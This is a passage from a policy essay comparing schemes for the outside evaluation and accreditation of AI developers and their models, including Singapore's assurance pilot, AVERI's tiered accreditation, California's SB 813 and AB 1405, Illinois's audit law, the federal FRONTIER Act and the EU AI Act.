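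The department promised to bring together a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills evaluators need, and guidance on what information they should get. The code could later become the basis for a professional certificate or register. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

British officials had earlier counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. Andrew Freedman's estimate for the whole field is a few dozen organizations. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different kinds of organization. The British figure includes many firms that sell compliance advice or software, few of which could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. A certificate in AI assurance would therefore need to specify the kind of work its holder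 can do.

Singapore has concentrated on giving evaluators practice. In early 2025, its AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology agency, IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested applications that were in use or nearly ready for use, such as tools for summarizing documents and answering customers' questions, rather than the underlying models.

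The organizers drew four main lessons from the pilot:

- The risks worth testing depend on the application. A hospital's summarizing tool and an airline's chatbot can use the same model and fail in quite different ways.
- Almost nobody had suitable test data ready. The testers often had to create it, with help from people who knew the business.
- Looking only at the final answer can miss the cause of a failure. If a chatbot searches a company's files before it answers, the tester should check whether it found the right file.
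- AI graders are useful for large tests, but people need to design them carefully and check their decisions.

These lessons are credible because similar problems appeared in the International Network's exercises. But participation was voluntary, and a company that expects to do badly is less likely to join. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how to organize testing than about how safe such applications usually are. Singapore followed it in July 2025 with a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents.

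A pilot like this could help decide what an accreditation scheme should require. If 16 firms all find that they need the client's staff to help write test cases, there would be practical evidence for requiring those staff to be involved. Having two or three firms test the same application without seeing one another's work would be even more informative, because it would show how much the result depends on the tester.

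### AVERI and tiered accreditation

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is trying to build a profession for auditing frontier developers. In its first major paper, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting individuals and organizations.

Individuals would first show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. An organization's accreditation would depend on how many qualified staff it had and how well it controlled the quality of its work. Governments could require this accreditation for some contracts. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit in a limited role.

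The specialty endorsements are a good idea, because a hacking expert may know little about biological viruses. Letting people without accreditation take part is also important while skilled evaluators are scarce. NTIA warned that credentials that are too strict or too concentrated could artificially reduce the number of evaluators. Suppose 40 organizations can do useful work and a demanding scheme accredits eight. A developer that must use an accredited evaluator has to choose among those eight, and some will be busy or have conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to enlarge the pool.

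### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation is of little use unless someone revokes it when evaluators do bad work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

The AI version would be a nonprofit, so it could compete for staff by paying more than a government agency. It would write standards for auditors, inspect their work and track the quality of the whole field. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would have to approve its standards. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving a significant share of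 the seats to people from outside both AI and auditing.

One of its inspection methods would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat but would be harder in AI, because the developer has to give the second auditor access. Developers and evaluators could prepare now by including a right to a repeat audit in their contracts.

The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the accounting board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct. An AI oversight body would face the same risk in a much smaller field, where its inspectors and the evaluators they inspect may well be former colleagues. It would need its own cooling-off periods and should wait until the last minute to choose some of the audits it inspects.

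Creating such a body would require new laws. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public reviews of auditors' work at least every quarter. Reviewers would check whether reports contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, whether they meet AEF-1, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The last check is the most useful preparation for accreditation, because if competent auditors often disagree about the same evidence, a certificate does little to help a customer decide which of them to believe.

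Brundage and colleagues warn that standardization could lock in immature practices, so accreditation can come too early. For example, an accreditation scheme written in late 2024 might reasonably have required evaluators to run SWE-bench Verified. By 2026 OpenAI no longer considered that benchmark a useful measure of coding ability, but accredited evaluators would have had to keep running it until the scheme changed. Developers would also have had a reason to train their models for the required test.

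Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. For example, a scheme could require auditors to show that their tests bring out a model's full abilities, but not specify which tests to use. But vague goals let a weak auditor claim to have met them, and let a developer shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal therefore depends on inspectors who can judge whether an unfamiliar method is good. Until there are enough of them, a scheme should grant accreditation for short terms, perhaps a year, and publish exactly which kinds of work each evaluator has shown it can do.

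## Laws that require or license outside evaluation

Accreditation can show that an evaluator is competent, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. Governments can require outside evaluation, license the evaluators, test models themselves, or settle for promises from developers. American politicians tried or proposed all of these in 2026.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new official term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page agreement that isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has four layers:

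1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outsider.

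Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign. Neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or the executives who came from AMD and Palantir.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and hasn't promised to publish the report. A company could probably meet its commitment by paying a consultant to check its monitoring once. The board committee is the most useful part of the accord because it gives an evaluator someone to go to if managers ignore a warning.

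The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law, so the companies may be drafting the rules that will bind them.

### Fathom's licensing model

In June 2025 the nonprofit Fathom proposed that governments license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether AI developers meet safety criteria. The government would set the required outcomes, and the IVOs would decide how to test for them. For example, a state might require that a chatbot almost never encourage a teenager to self-harm. An IVO could replace its tests for this when models changed, without waiting for lawmakers to amend a statute.

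Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. A licensed evaluator has more to lose, because a government that catches it doing this can revoke its license, and it would then lose most of its business.

Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, but it has a stake in the idea because it sponsored California's IVO bill and helped draft the federal one.

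### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an evaluator.

Senate Bill 813 sets up a voluntary version of Fathom's model. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies a market price, but the fee can't depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

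Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. If it redacts part of the report, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings about a developer.

The law is weaker than the July version of the bill, which is described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) and would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum and an advanced safety standard. The final law has no commission and no safety standard. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicants qualify. California adopted Fathom's model for selecting evaluators, but not its requirement that the government decide what counts as safe enough.

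Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The main rules for registered auditors are:

- They can't audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
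- They can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with significant responsibility for what they are auditing.
- They must tell the company what they didn't assess and where they lacked evidence or access.
- They must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years and can't punish employees who report misconduct.

Anyone can report a registered auditor to the agency. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it first has to give the auditor a chance to respond or fix the problem.

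A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a new model can hack into a network probably wouldn't count, so much of what METR or Irregular does could continue without registration. Licensed accountants are also exempt from several of the rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the field, but those standards weren't written for judging tests of a model's biological weapons capabilities.

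Lawmakers also weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating the day after finishing a favorable report.

The register will matter most if California also requires audits. As of July 2026, the state had never enacted a law requiring AI audits, and lawmakers had dropped audit requirements from at least two bills that later passed. Trade associations had argued that the field was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards. The committee's staff concluded from this that rules for auditors had to come first, and the two new laws provide roughly that.

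### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, which OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported, on July 6, 2026. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting January 1, 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

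The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any significant departures from it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says developers must also publish redacted reports, while the California committee's summary mentions only a high-level summary of the findings.

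Illinois' audit checks whether a developer follows the law, not whether its models are safe. Each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company with a weak plan could get a clean audit by following it carefully. Illinois doesn't license the auditors, but it requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

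The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

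### The FRONTIER Act and other state measures

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to use IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In September it was still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarizes the duties for two sizes of developer:

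| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year | The annual audit, plus an assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

The two duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a startup that spent $5 billion on a very capable model but hadn't sold anything would have neither. The government could raise the thresholds later, which would reduce the number of companies covered.

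A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs and could revoke a license for misrepresentation or loss of independence. The IVO would see unredacted material and judge whether the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This question is harder than the one Illinois auditors must answer, because a developer could follow its plan perfectly and still not reduce the risk enough.

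After an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion. The report would go to the Under Secretary within 30 days and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would see only a summary and a redacted version of the annual audit. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, with final orders generally lasting up to 90 days unless renewed.

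Other states have started smaller efforts. CNBC reports that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps to implement IVOs. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed California's SB 813, describes Connecticut's SB 5 as a pilot program and also mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but doesn't require the evaluator to be an outsider. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds rules on outside evaluation in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

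Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models for systemic risks, with adequate access, information and time. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. It can also skip the step if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

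The exception for a failed search is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make its search fail by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. The EU's AI Office should ask any developer that claims the exception what terms it offered and who turned them down.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the maximum in Illinois.

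The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems mostly don't require an outside check. These rules have been postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for safety components in products. A company that sells AI for hiring, education or credit scoring checks its own product. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need a check by an accredited outside organization, called a "notified body", unless the company has fully applied the relevant European standards. If those standards remain late, many biometric systems will need the outside check. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, needs a notified body when the law on that product already requires one.

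Britain has no similar law for frontier models. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks, disclosure of risks and human oversight. Britain wants to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Who is covered | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator checks | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
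|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | The company | Whether controls and monitoring work | A board committee | The board should have it fixed; no penalty |
| California's SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | The company, from designated IVOs | Risks of an AI system or model | Whoever the contract allows | No penalty; a court can consider the audit |
| Illinois | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer | Compliance with the law | State officials, and the public in shortened or redacted form | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
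| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO assessment | Very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Whether safeguards are good enough | Department of Commerce | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation of the Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The developer | Systemic risks of the model | AI Office | The developer must address unacceptable risks; fines for breaking the Act |
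| AI Office evaluation | Developers of general-purpose models | AI Office | Compliance or systemic risk | AI Office | Orders to reduce the risk; fines |
| EU check by a notified body | Some biometric systems and products | Usually the company | Compliance with the Act | The company and regulators | No certificate, so no sale |

California's register of auditors isn't in the table because it regulates auditors without creating a new kind of check.

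The developer usually chooses the evaluator, even when the law requires the evaluation. These laws differ much more in who learns the result and what consequences it can have.

### Does licensing stop developers from shopping around?

Supporters of licensing say it prevents developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would help by barring unlicensed evaluators from doing the six-monthly assessments, but a very large developer would still retain a licensed IVO "of its choice", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill. If one of five licensed IVOs were noticeably more lenient than the rest, a developer could choose it every time, but would get it only 20% of the time under random assignment.

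Licensing therefore removes the worst evaluators, but developers still have a reason to look for the most lenient of the rest. Assigning evaluators at random, which was part of the successful reform in Gujarat, would do more. If lawmakers think that goes too far, they could borrow two rules from the EU. A company applying to a notified body must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must tell the others. Congress could add both rules to the FRONTIER Act and still let developers choose their evaluators.

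### Narrow scope, capture and legal protection

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, doesn't oppose outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites as an example New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the hiring decision, and employers mostly judge for themselves whether theirs do.

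The compulsory American measures are open to the same criticism. The Illinois measure and the federal FRONTIER Act concentrate on catastrophic risks, which the FRONTIER Act defines as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, so an IVO could approve a developer whose chatbot regularly gives bad medical advice. California's IVOs can assess any kind of AI risk, but only if someone hires them. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect minors and to regulate how businesses use AI, so a state could still require audits of hospitals' chatbots.

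Another danger is capture, in which developers gain too much influence over the people who check them. Both California laws let an evaluator take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, and SB 813 requires the working groups that help set the criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies. Those groups must also include AI safety experts, and IVOs have to report funding changes that affect their independence. These protections are useful, but companies can still pay their own evaluators. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic also favors, would do more to protect evaluators' independence.

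CDT also warns that outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. An early draft of SB 813, for example, would have given developers of certified models a defense against some injury lawsuits. The final law has no such defense. If a model harms someone, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company can tell the jury that it passed, and the victim's lawyer can show that the audit was narrow or out of date.

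The FRONTIER Act would instead give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except when willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk. There is a case for this, since even METR couldn't survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, and few evaluators would accept the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity also means an IVO risks less by being lenient, especially when the public can't read its report. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, because a careless IVO would still be liable up to the cap.

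### Too many rules and too few evaluators

TechNet argued that a separate Californian scheme would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept an audit done for a similar requirement. The FRONTIER Act would go much further by preventing states from imposing their own auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers in relation to catastrophic risk. That would be simpler for companies, but it could override the audit requirement in Illinois. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, no state could set stricter ones in those areas.

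The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection to the July version of SB 813, arguing that no seven-member commission could know enough to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. Lawmakers responded by removing the commission, though it might have been better to give it more expert staff, as the committee's analysis had suggested.

There may also be too few evaluators to meet the demand. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. A license doesn't solve this, and may give a weak test more authority than it deserves. The long lead times in Illinois and California give evaluators time to train more people. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, monitor whether there are enough IVOs. In Europe, the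 think tank interface wants the AI Office and national governments to pay for competitions and grants to help new evaluators get started.

### Government testing or voluntary arrangements

Some people want the government to have a more direct role. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a system like the one for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This proposal is much stronger than the accord Amodei signed three months later, which doesn't include any power to block or reverse a release.

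The Trump administration has preferred voluntary testing. An executive order in June 2026 created a framework for the federal government to examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). Developers can decline to take part. When the government tests models directly, developers can't shop around for a more lenient evaluator. But direct testing depends on the government's honesty and skill, and the public can easily lose the benefit, as the White House showed when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

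The EU's arrangement is the most sensible approach to evaluating dangerous capabilities. Private evaluators do the regular work, and a public body can run its own tests when it doubts their results. The FRONTIER Act gives the government an emergency power to suspend a model, but it would be safer if the government also tested a sample of the models that IVOs have assessed.

Voluntary arrangements have a clear advantage in speed. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise, while developers in Illinois don't need an auditor until 2028. Freedman thinks it will be "really difficult" for companies and evaluators to work out terms on their own, but considers the practice worth doing while the government's role is unclear.

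Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can also give an evaluator as little time as it likes. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should therefore specify how extensive evaluations must be, as well as requiring them. None of the American measures sets a minimum number of testing days. Adding one, with an exception for minor updates, would be a simple improvement.

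Developers and evaluators can put the best parts of these laws into their contracts now. A contract could require the evaluator to list what it didn't assess, as California will from 2029, and give the evaluator the access to unredacted material that the FRONTIER Act would guarantee. It could also include the 12-month ban on job moves that California's lawmakers removed.
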